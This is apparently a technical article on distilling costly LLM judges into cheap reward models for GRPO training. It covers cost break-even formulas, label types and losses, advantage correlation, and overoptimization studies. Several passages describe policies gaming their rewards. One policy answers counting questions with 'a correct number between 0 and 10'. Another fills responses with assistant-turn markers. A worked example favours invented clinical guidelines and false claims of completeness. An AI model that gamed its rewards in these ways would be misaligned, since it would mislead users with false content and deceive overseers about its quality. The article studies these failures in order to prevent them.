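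GRPO moved ahead of RGSD on the scientific rubrics when a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, replaced GPT-4o-mini for Qwen-2.5-7B. GRPO scored 39.2 and RGSD 35.9. On the medical rubrics the two were nearly level, at 36.7 and 36.8. RGSD therefore seems a good substitute for a cheap judge, but replacing a strong judge with it might reduce quality.

GRPO's gains on the Qwen-2.5 models also came with longer responses. In one medical run, GRPO raised the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%, and RGSD raised it to 35.1%. A language model checked the claims, so these figures are only supporting evidence.

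RGSD is limited because the teacher is the same model as the student and can only pass on what it already does when given the rubric. In the main experiments, students recovered about 20% of the teacher's advantage on medical prompts and 11% on scientific ones. A developer can measure this advantage before committing to a run by having the model answer some prompts with and without the rubric. If the difference is small, the student can gain little from RGSD.

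### The break-even point

Distilling the judge into a scalar model has an initial cost that the run has to recover. Let L be the number of responses the judge labels for training, T the cost of training the scalar model, and c_J and c_S the cost of scoring one response with the judge and with the scalar model. For a run of N responses, using the judge throughout costs N·c_J. Distilling costs L·c_J for the labels, T for the training and N·c_S for the scoring. The two costs are equal when

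N·c_J = L·c_J + T + N·c_S

so distilling is cheaper when

N > (L·c_J + T) / (c_J − c_S)

In the invented run, the first training costs $200, and 10,000 labelled responses at $0.056 each cost $560. The break-even point is $760 / $0.0559, or about 13,600 responses, which the run passes in its 27th step.

A scalar model's scores cost so little that the break-even run length is close to L + T/c_J. The run must exceed the labelled set by the number of responses the judge could have graded for the price of the training. That excess is about 3,600 responses if the judge costs $0.056 per response, and about 29,000 if it grades the whole rubric in one call at $0.007. The table applies the exact formula to both prices, and to the price per response in the $12 run by Rao and Callison-Burch.

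| Judge | Cost per response | Break-even, responses | Break-even, steps | Saving over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per criterion | $0.056 | 13,600 | 27 | $27,861 |
| One call per response | $0.007 | 39,100 | 77 | $3,263 |
| At Rao and Callison-Burch's price | $0.00094 | 250,000 | 489 | $219 |

The actual run by Rao and Callison-Burch had only 12,800 responses, so distilling on these terms would have cost them far more than it saved. A scalar model also saves less when the alternative is a small generative judge. If labeling and training cost the same for both, the scalar model would save only about $1,100 over the invented run, because scoring would cost $51 instead of $1,147.

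Cheaper labels make a run break even sooner but add little to the total saving. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used only 500 labelled responses, which cost about $2.43. With 500 labels, the invented run would break even in its 8th step. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaced GPT-4 with grading programs to label 20,000 pairs of responses, at roughly a fiftieth of the API cost, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. With that discount, the invented run would also break even in its 8th step, but the discount would save only $549. When a run is long and the judge is expensive, a developer has little reason to economize on labels if more labels would improve the scalar model.

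The formula leaves out several costs. A refresh that used 1,000 new verdicts would cost $156 with separate calls, including $100 for compute, and auditing 5,000 responses over the run would cost $280. After ten such refreshes and the audit, distilling would still save about $26,000 with separate calls, but only about $2,200 with one call per response. A week of an engineer's time, at an assumed $100 an hour, costs $4,000, which is about a seventh of the first saving but more than the second. The engineering cost per run falls if several runs can share the same reward model. The formula also covers only cases where either the judge or the scalar model scores every response, although a developer can send just the uncertain comparisons to the judge.

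The cost of a worse reward is harder to estimate, because the developer may have to discard the run. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a policy that learned to exploit a badly designed verifier after more than 500 training iterations. When asked to count something, the policy would answer "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some reward models based on language models gave this answer a high score. A distilled model that failed at the same point in the invented run would have passed its break-even point hundreds of steps earlier. Continuing to use a language model as the judge does not remove this risk, since the reward models that the policy exploited here were themselves based on language models.

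### What developers chose

Several training reports from 2025 and 2026 describe keeping a generative judge in the training loop, often for the quality of the reward. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a judge from a 235-billion-parameter model. The company cited research in which judges generalized better than conventional scalar models, and expected this to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing the task well. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same base model for its judge and, to obtain a high-quality signal, compared every pair of responses to each prompt, which is the most compute-intensive of the comparison schemes above.

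*GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, scalar models and judges so that each would make up for the weaknesses of the others. Its developers valued scalar models for their efficient training and low-variance rewards, but considered them easier for a policy to exploit.

Others kept a judge but used a smaller model. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee built one on an 8-billion-parameter model because it wanted a reward model that could explain why one answer was better. Shopee trained the judge before the main run and then froze it. When there was a reference answer, a response earned 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise, so each response needed only one comparison. StepFun cited cost and delay as reasons for using a smaller judge, but still chose one that generates text. RecGPT-V2, a recommendation system, is an exception because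 its developers distilled their judge into a reward model.

In direct comparisons, judges outperform scalar reward models by less than these choices might suggest. *SHE* (2025), which trains a model to rate the relevance of shopping results, tested both in the same pipeline. The policy scored 77.66 on macro F1 with a judge, 77.31 with a scalar model and 77.04 with neither. The developers objected that the scalar model gave no reasons for its scores, which made errors hard to diagnose. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training with a judge beat training with a scalar model by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval2 when the judge's probabilities served as the reward, and by 5.5 points when the judge compared all pairs. Nvidia's use of all pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* is consistent with that result, but it is not the cheapest way to use a judge.

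## Training the cheap model on the judge's verdicts

Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a set, and the judge grades them. The developer sets some of the prompts aside for testing and trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the judge's verdicts on the rest. If the student passes its tests, the developer freezes its weights and uses it to score responses during reinforcement learning.

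### Collecting the labels

The responses should come from the policy that the run will train, because the student will have to score those first. Each prompt needs several responses, since GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. In the invented run, the 10,000 labelled responses could be 8 for each of 1,250 prompts.

The developer might use 1,000 of these prompts for training, 100 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 150 for the final test. All 8 responses to a prompt have to go into the same set. Otherwise the student could learn during training that a particular prompt usually gets low scores, then look accurate on that prompt's test responses without being able to tell good ones from bad.

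A judge often gives the same response different grades on different occasions. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories out of 100, and its grades for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging four grades per response would halve the standard deviation but raise the labelling cost in the invented run from $560 to $2,240.

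For the same $2,240, the judge could grade 40,000 different responses once each. That is probably the better choice for training data, because the student can average out random errors across many examples and also sees more variety. Repeated gradings are more useful in the test set, where noise limits how well any student can appear to do. If the true scores of responses to one prompt have standard deviation s and the judge's noise has standard deviation e, a perfect student's correlation with the judge's grades would be

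s / √(s² + e²)

With s = 5 and e = 4.5, this is 0.74. Averaging four gradings raises it to 0.91. Three extra gradings for each of the 1,200 test responses in the invented run would cost about $202.

### Four kinds of label

A judge's verdict can be a score, a preference, a ranking or a set of judgments on individual criteria. Each form suits a different loss, the quantity that training reduces. The formulas below use r(y) for the student's score for response y and omit the prompt for brevity.

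If the label is a score s, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(y) − s)²

Training the student to predict the judge's overall score keeps the size of the differences between responses and puts every prompt on one scale, but it discards which criteria each response met. It can also teach the student to predict how hard a prompt is rather than which responses to it are better. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts, because some prompts are harder than others, and 0.1 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts then account for 80% of the variance. A student that gave every response its prompt's average score would correlate with the judge at 0.89, but every advantage computed from its scores would be zero. Subtracting each prompt's average from the labels before training removes this shortcut.

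A preference label records only which of two responses the judge considers better. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here y₁ is the response the judge prefers, and σ turns the difference between the student's two scores into a probability that the judge prefers y₁. Suppose the student scores the judge's preferred response at 0.4 and the other at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores have swapped, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The size of the gradient with respect to the difference is 1 minus the probability, so it shrinks from 0.69 to 0.31. If the difference grows to 3, the loss is only 0.05.

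A preference records which of two responses the judge scored higher, but not by how much. The label is the same whether the judge scored them 0.78 and 0.60 or 0.78 and 0.10, and a tie produces no label. Adding the same number to both of the student's scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero, but such shifts don't affect GRPO. A developer who already has scores can turn them into preferences without calling the judge again. Eight graded responses per prompt form up to 28 pairs, so the 1,000 training prompts could supply up to 28,000, although pairs that share a response are not independent evidence.

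A ranking covers several responses at once. One listwise loss compares each response with all those ranked below it:

loss = −Σ log [ e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + Σ e^r(y′)) ]

The outer sum runs over every response y that has others below it, and the inner sum runs over the responses y′ ranked below y. With a single lower-ranked response, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss. A ranking can contain ties because the loss never compares two responses at the same level. Like a preference, a ranking does not record how far apart the levels are.

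When the judge checks a rubric, it produces a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. The student can predict these separately, and the matching loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ [ zⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − zⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ]

where zⱼ is 1 if the judge found criterion j satisfied and 0 if not, and pⱼ is the student's probability that it is satisfied. The reward is then the weighted average of the probabilities. If the judge graded a criterion three times and said yes twice, zⱼ can simply be 0.67.

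Criterion labels keep the most detail. The 8,000 training responses in the invented run yield 64,000 of them, and the developer can change the weights of the criteria later without new labels. However, they don't record differences in quality between two responses that both satisfy a criterion. Scoring also costs more, because the student has to read the criterion along with the response. If the student read each response separately for each of the eight criteria, scoring a response would cost up to $0.0008 instead of $0.0001. Scoring the whole run would cost about $410 instead of $51, which is still under 2% of the judge's bill.

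All four kinds of label leave out the judge's written reasoning. Ye and Benton found that a cheap grader trained only on scores was easier to over-optimize than one trained on the full gradings.

### Richer labels and cheaper ones

Most distilled reward models learn from a judge's preferences, which are only a small part of what the judge can provide. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes three more things from the judge. The student has 3 billion parameters, and the judge is either GPT-4o or the open model Qwen3-14B. In the basic version, four other models write responses to 10,000 instructions, the judge picks the better of two responses to each, and the student learns from these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.

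The first addition is the judge's scores. Instead of only learning which response is better, the student learns the difference between the two scores:

loss = [ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) − (s₁ − s₂) ]²

This keeps the size of the difference, and the general level of the prompt cancels out.

The judge also edits responses. It writes its own response to the instruction, explains why the rejected response falls short, and then changes the rejected response as little as possible to bring it up to standard. In one example, the question is how to get the last element of a Python list. The rejected response gives `L[0]`, which returns the first element, and the edited one gives `L[-1]` in an otherwise identical sentence. The student cannot tell two such responses apart by length or formatting. To make the scores consistent, the judge receives the rejected response's score when it grades the edited one.

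Finally, Zhou and colleagues keep training the student on ordinary text prediction, using the judge's responses. This is meant to preserve its general language ability while it learns to score. The table shows the student's accuracy after adding each part.

| Training | RewardBench, GPT-4o as judge | RM-Bench, GPT-4o as judge | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B as judge | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
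| Preferences only | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Score differences | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Edited responses added | 76.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| Text prediction added | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |

The improvement partly carried over to policies. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on two sets of prompts. With the full method, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 17.9 to 20.1 with one set and to 19.9 with the other. GPT-4o both judged the student's training data and graded the policies, so these scores partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4o's preferences.

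The full method's advantage was largest when data was scarce. With only 1,000 instructions and GPT-4o as the judge, the student trained on preferences scored 50.3 on RewardBench, about the same as guessing, while the full method reached 76.1. However, the full method requires much more output from the judge per instruction, including a response, a diagnosis, an edit and scores. The comparison therefore measures the gain for a fixed number of instructions, and the gain for a fixed budget would be smaller.

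The edited responses also make the training data less like the policy's own writing. A developer preparing for a particular run could have the judge edit the policy's responses instead of other models' responses, so that at least one response in each pair is on-policy.

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training that starts with a more elaborate judge and coarser verdicts. RecGPT-V2 recommends products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and writes short explanations for them. Its judge evaluates each aspect of quality separately, such as relevance or factual accuracy, and a further step combines the results into a grade of superior, average or bad. Failing any one aspect makes the overall grade bad.

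The developers decided against using this judge directly in reinforcement learning because running several evaluation steps per response would take too much compute. Its three grades were also too coarse to reflect small improvements in the policy, and some responses in a group of eight would always tie. Instead, the developers copied the judge, which they had built on a 32-billion-parameter model, and replaced its output layer with a head that returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained the copy with the listwise loss above to score superior responses higher than average ones, and average ones higher than bad ones.

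They compared this listwise reward model with a pointwise version, which learned from each response separately. The policy that predicts product tags had a hit rate of 32.60% with the listwise model and 31.24% with the pointwise one. Human annotators rated 40.73% of its explanations as high quality with the listwise model and 37.64% with the pointwise one.

These results favour listwise training, but they do not show how much distillation reduced quality, because the comparison did not include a policy trained directly on the original judge. The judge's labels never distinguish between two superior responses, so any difference in the student's continuous scores for them is extrapolation. The judge agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time on whether an explanation was superior.

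Another approach makes the labels cheaper. In *Codifying the Judge*, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short Python programs, each scoring one aspect of a response, such as readability or how closely it matches the question. Each program picks the higher-scoring of two responses, or abstains if the scores are close. The researchers keep the programs that do best on a few hundred labelled pairs, and a statistical model combines those programs' choices into one preference.

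They then trained a student model once on the programs' labels and once on GPT-4's, using the same 3-billion-parameter model as Zhou and colleagues. They did this for two collections of 20,000 response pairs, Prometheus and JudgeLM.

| Pairs | Source of labels | API cost | Accuracy on GPT-4's test labels, % | RewardBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.23 | 52.23 |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.20 | 55.83 |
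| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.24 | 57.52 |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.79 | 61.57 |

A developer who wants to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts would lose 5 to 7 points of accuracy by using the programs. The programs' advantage on RewardBench is not very impressive, because all four students score fairly close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. With half as many pairs, the basic version of the student in *RM-Distiller* reached at least 70%.

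In the same experiments, the programs agreed with GPT-4 on 88.78% of the Prometheus test pairs and 81.13% of the JudgeLM test pairs when they graded them directly. The students trained on the programs' labels agreed with GPT-4 slightly more often, on 92.20% and 82.79%. If the test pairs were the same, the students had averaged out some of the errors in their labels. This supports spending money on grading more responses before grading the same ones repeatedly, at least when the errors are not too consistent.

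### A worked case with a 1.7-billion-parameter student

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues carry out the whole distillation process, from the first labels to a trained policy. The task is answering science questions, each with its own rubric of 6 to 11 criteria, and GPT-4o is the reference judge.

The student is Qwen3-1.7B, and its own weights never change. It reads the question, the response and one criterion, followed by a question about whether the response satisfies the criterion. A small classifier called a linear probe then converts the model's internal state at the last token into a probability:

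pⱼ = σ(u · hⱼ + b)

Here hⱼ is the internal state, a long list of numbers, and training changes only the weights u and the constant b. Xie and colleagues fit them to GPT-4o's verdicts with binary cross-entropy and use the weighted average of the probabilities as the reward. They don't round the probabilities to yes or no, which makes ties less likely.

The reinforcement learning experiments used 500 labelled responses, 450 for training and 50 for choosing settings. GPT-4o's 3,766 verdicts on these cost about $2.43, or roughly half a cent per response. The judge in the invented run would have cost $28 for the same number of responses. GPT-4o was cheaper partly because it graded the whole rubric in one call and wrote only a short justification for each criterion.

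Before training any policies, Xie and colleagues compared three ways to get a verdict from a small model: using a probe, having the model write the verdict, and comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The table shows how well each method agreed with GPT-4o on 300 held-out questions, measured by macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages performance on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores below 0.5.

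| Model | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

When the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote its verdicts, most of its errors were too lenient. It wrongly accepted 33.7% of all the criteria, compared with 6.7% for the probe. For example, one response to a question about how stars release energy said only that hydrogen fuses into helium. In its written verdict, the model accepted this response as meeting a criterion that required an explanation of how mass becomes energy, while the probe and GPT-4o both rejected it.

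The comparison was biased towards the probe, because only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels. When Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.708, closing about two thirds of the gap with the probe. On a second dataset with a simpler, fixed rubric format, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts were more accurate than the probe's, at 0.902 against 0.875.

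The probe needed few labels. With labelled responses to 50 training questions, two per question, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.767. This rose to 0.805 with 100 questions, 0.828 with 500 and 0.834 with 1,000. More complicated classifiers added less than 0.01. Averaging the state over all the tokens, instead of reading it at the last one, lowered the score to 0.761.

These figures may overstate how well the probe would score a policy's responses. Of the two responses to each question, one was the dataset's reference answer and Qwen3-4B wrote the other. If GPT-4o tended to grade one source higher, the probe could gain accuracy by distinguishing the two sources. Even a probe on the model's first layer, which does very little processing of the text, reached 0.738. In reinforcement learning, all the responses come from the same policy, so this cue would disappear.

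Xie and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. Each run used 8 prompts per step and 4 responses per prompt. The researchers compared the policies at step 800, after 25,600 responses per run. GPT-4o graded the policies' answers to 100 held-out questions.

| Source of the reward | Policy's rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
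| Probe, 0.6B | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced the best policy and used much less computation than the 8-billion-parameter judge. Scoring took 2.33 hours in total with the probe and 24.98 hours with the judge, but elapsed time fell by only 21%, from 11 hours and 12 minutes to 8 hours and 52 minutes.

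The larger probes agreed more closely with GPT-4o but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes' scores had saturated, with nearly all of them close to the maximum. At step 800, the 8-billion-parameter probe gave an average reward of 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group, compared with 0.911 and 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. GRPO would still turn differences of 0.0005 into full-sized advantages, but these would be mostly noise.

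This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The measurements cover only eight groups of four responses per reward source, all from late in training. The policy may have learned to write responses that the larger probe scored near 1 regardless of quality, which would make saturation a result of the failure as well as a cause. In one example, the policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter probe filled its response with repeated markers that normally open an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Measurements from the start of training would help distinguish these explanations.

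In the main result, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's lead of 0.049 over the 8-billion-parameter judge could be chance, because their intervals overlap and each run used a single random seed. The judge was also a weak baseline, since its instructions forbade any explanation and it had not been trained for the task. A judge that reasoned first would have been slower, and perhaps more accurate.

The experiment does not include the most relevant comparison for distillation, a policy trained directly on GPT-4o's verdicts. Grading all 25,600 responses with GPT-4o would have cost about $124, or roughly half a cent each.

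GPT-4o provided both the training labels and the final grades, so a policy that learned to exploit GPT-4o's errors would have looked better than it was. Two checks make it unlikely that this explains all of the improvement. A member of the research team compared 100 pairs of responses without knowing which policy had written each one, and preferred the trained policy in 72 and the untrained policy in 6, with the rest tied or undecided. Accuracy also rose from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Both checks support the claim that the cheap reward model works, but they don't show that it works better than the 8-billion-parameter judge, because neither included the policy trained on that judge.

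### Tests before the run

The obvious first test is how closely the student agrees with the judge on held-out prompts. Accuracy can be misleading when most labels are the same. If 90% of criteria are satisfied, a student that always answers yes is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47. Agreement between two strong judges is a useful reference point. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 regrade a sample of GPT-4o's labels, and the two had a macro-F1 of 0.853. A student that scored much higher than this against GPT-4o would probably be reproducing some of GPT-4o's quirks.

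A reward model that agrees closely with the judge can still produce a poor policy, as the larger probes did. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this the "proxy gap". It arises partly because agreement scores usually combine differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only differences between responses to the same prompt affect GRPO.

Advantage correlation measures the relevant part directly. For each held-out prompt, the developer computes the advantages of the same responses twice, once from the student's scores and once from the judge's. The correlation for a prompt with n responses is

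ρ = (1/n) Σ ÂᵢAᵢ

where Âᵢ is the student's advantage for response i and Aᵢ is the judge's. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, because advantages already have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (leaving aside the small constant ε). The advantage correlation is the average of ρ over all the prompts.

In the group from the first section, the judge's rewards were 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15, and the advantages were +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. If the student scores the same responses 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, it swaps the top two, and its advantages are about +0.45, +1.34, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying each response's two advantages gives four products that add up to 2.86, and ρ is their mean, 0.72.

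There is a simple reason why this number should predict progress. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) derives it for a different property of responses, but the argument works for any number attached to a response, including the judge's score. A small GRPO step with learning rate α changes the logarithm of response i's probability by about αÂᵢ, which multiplies the probability by about 1 + αÂᵢ. If the responses in the group were equally likely to begin with, the expected judge score after the step is

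(1/n) Σ (1 + αÂᵢ)Jᵢ = J̄ + α × Cov(Â, J) = J̄ + α × ρ × SD(J)

where Jᵢ is the judge's score for response i, and J̄ and SD(J) are the average and standard deviation of those scores. The covariance appears because the advantages average zero. It equals ρ × SD(J) because they have a standard deviation of 1.

In the example, SD(J) is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.72, so a step guided by the student raises the expected judge score by about 0.18α, compared with 0.25α for a step guided by the judge. The student's rewards therefore initially produce 72% as much progress as the judge's. If the correlation is negative, training lowers the expected judge score from the start.

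This is only a first-order argument. It assumes that the step is small and that each response's probability moves independently, although all of them depend on the same weights. It also applies to the policy on which the developer measured the correlation, and the correlation can fall as the policy changes. Another weakness of the plain average is that it counts every prompt equally, even though the formula shows that prompts with a larger SD(J) contribute more to progress. On prompts where the judge's scores barely differ, ρ mostly reflects grading noise.

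To test the measure in practice, Ye and Benton gave cheap graders different prompts and measured each one's advantage correlation with the expert before training, using 50 story-writing prompts with 16 responses each. Graders that used a rubric and had a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. Some graders that relied on worked examples also had high correlations, but the policies over-optimized against them sooner. Ye and Benton call the measure a useful heuristic. It gives good grounds for rejecting graders with low correlations, but is not enough to approve the others.

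In the invented run, the 150 test prompts already have 8 graded responses each, so measuring advantage correlation requires no new judge calls. A separate test as large as the one by Ye and Benton would need 800 gradings and cost about $45.

A developer can use the same responses to check for saturation. Xie and colleagues counted a group as saturated when all four of its rewards exceeded 0.95. All the sampled groups were saturated with the 8-billion-parameter probe, compared with one in eight with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. A developer can also compare the spread of the student's scores within each group with the spread of the judge's. If the student's scores are probabilities bunched near 1, using the values from before the σ function is applied may restore some differences, but it cannot recover distinctions the student never learned.

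The student should also score some responses that the current policy did not write, because the policy will change during training. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other model families to their test set without retraining the probe, its macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half the responses in the enlarged set were the original ones, so agreement on the new ones alone was probably lower. Changing the subject had a smaller effect. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics.

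Responses from other models are an imperfect substitute for those the policy will write later, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses the student overrates. It makes sense to include deliberately bad responses as well. Zhou and colleagues used EvalBiasBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead a reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the student trained only on preferences chose correctly 30.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the student trained with the full method. A developer can build a smaller test by padding responses with filler, repeating sentences or adding stray formatting markers, and checking that the student's scores do not rise.

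## What happens when a policy is trained against the cheap model

Tests of the distilled reward model before RL training can only use responses that already exist. Training then moves the policy towards new responses, including some that the reward model scores too highly.

### Copying error and judging error

The distilled model's score for a response is a sum:

score = people's rating + (judge's score − people's rating) + (distilled score − judge's score)

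People's rating here means the average rating the intended users would give after reading the response carefully. The judging error is the difference between the judge's score and people's rating. The copying error is the difference between the distilled model's score and the judge's.

GRPO works only with the total. As the previous section showed, a small GRPO step changes the average of any number attached to a response in proportion to that number's covariance with the advantages. The gain in the distilled model's score therefore splits up in the same way:

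gain = α × [Cov(Â, people's rating) + Cov(Â, judging error) + Cov(Â, copying error)]

Since both errors are part of the score, responses with large positive errors tend to have high advantages, and training makes them more common. Suppose the judge's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the copying error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is uncorrelated with them. The variances are 0.01 and 0.0025, so a fifth of the first step's gain in score is copying error. Error that differs for every response mostly averages out over later batches, but error from a recurring feature, such as a phrase or a format, accumulates because the policy can produce that feature again.

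Suppose the prompts in the invented run are medical questions and the policy has two occasional habits. Sometimes it cites a clinical guideline that does not exist. The judge counts this as evidence, while people would mark it down. Sometimes it ends by claiming that the answer covers every important point. The judge and people slightly dislike this, but the distilled model overrates it, because such claims mostly appeared in thorough answers in its training data. A group of four responses might then look like this:

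| Response | People | Judge | Distilled model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −1.34 |
| With an invented guideline | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| With a closing claim | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| With both | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +1.34 |

The update most strongly favours the response that people like least. If the developer had the judge grade new responses with closing claims and retrained the distilled model until it matched the judge exactly, the highest score would go to the response with only the invented guideline, which people rate at 0.50. More labels from the same judge would repeat its score of 0.80 for that response. Correcting the judge's error requires a different source of information, such as a better judge, reference material, a revised rubric or human labels.

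The example also shows how a distilled model can pass its tests and still fail later. If one response in 1,000 has a closing claim before training, the 8,000 training responses contain about eight of them and the 1,200 test responses about one. An error of 0.25 on those responses adds 0.00025 to the average test error. If nine in ten responses later end with such a claim, the same error adds 0.225 to the average, even though the distilled model has not changed.

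Reward model errors do the most damage when they affect the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known solution to reward maximization with a KL penalty, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Here r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty, which limits drift from the original policy. The paper measures a response's true quality by its rank among the original policy's responses, then calculates the effect of a reward model that reverses part of that ranking. With β at 0.1 and a perfect reward model, the formula gives the trained policy a 90.0% win rate against the original. Reversing the order of the worst half of the responses lowers this only to 89.8%, but reversing the best half lowers it to 59.5%.

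Graders also tend to be less accurate on strong responses. Zhang and colleagues checked how often rubric scores predicted GPT-4.1's preference between two responses. The scores predicted it correctly for 66.2% of pairs from a base model but only 40.3% from a stronger model. Ties counted as errors, which partly explains why the second figure is below 50%. As a policy improves, its grader therefore has more trouble telling its responses apart.

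One of their experiments closely resembles the distillation in the invented run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter scalar model on GPT-4.1's preferences and used it to train policies on medical prompts. When the labelled pairs came from the policy's starting model, the trained policy won 26.8% of comparisons with a stronger model, as judged by GPT-4.1, and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. Adding pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate under GPT-4.1 to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed about the same, at 0.303.

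### Direct scorers and reasoning students

Measuring the copying error during training requires the judge to score the policy's new responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual experimental design. Researchers treat a strong model as the ground truth, train a smaller model on its labels, and train a policy on the smaller model's scores. They can then score the policy's responses with both models. In the paper's experiments, the smaller model's score kept rising after the strong model's score had started to fall.

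*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare two kinds of student. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which reasoned at length and graded responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 graded examples.

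Some students were direct scorers, which read the prompt and response and output a score without reasoning. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the student gave to each. For example, a student that gave 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9 would produce a reward of 8.4. Direct scorers are the study's closest equivalent to a distilled reward model because they produce a number from a single reading, although they use the language model's ordinary output layer instead of a scalar head.

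The reasoning students wrote out their reasoning before the score. They first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning and scores, then practised with GRPO. For a reference score s and a predicted score ŝ, the reward in this second stage was

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

or −1 if the student produced no valid score. The second stage mainly reduced the share of malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

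Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. When the student was a direct scorer, most policies eventually earned its maximum reward of 9. The reference judge's scores for these policies rose at first and then fell severely, whatever the size of the student, though larger students delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter direct scorer, and none prevented the fall.

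For policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning students, the reference judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed rapidly to a high level. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning student, which has 1.7 billion parameters, eventually declined, though less severely than those trained with a direct scorer of the same size.

This difference was barely visible in the agreement scores measured before training. The table shows several students' agreement with the reference judge on 738 held-out examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

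| Student | Agreement | Policy's later score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell severely |
| Direct scorer, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell severely |
| Reasoning student, 4B | 85.9 | Reached a high level |
| Reasoning student, 8B | 89.3 | Reached a high level |
| Reasoning student, 4B, no access to the judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Failed to reach a high level |
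| Reasoning student, 8B, no access to the judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |

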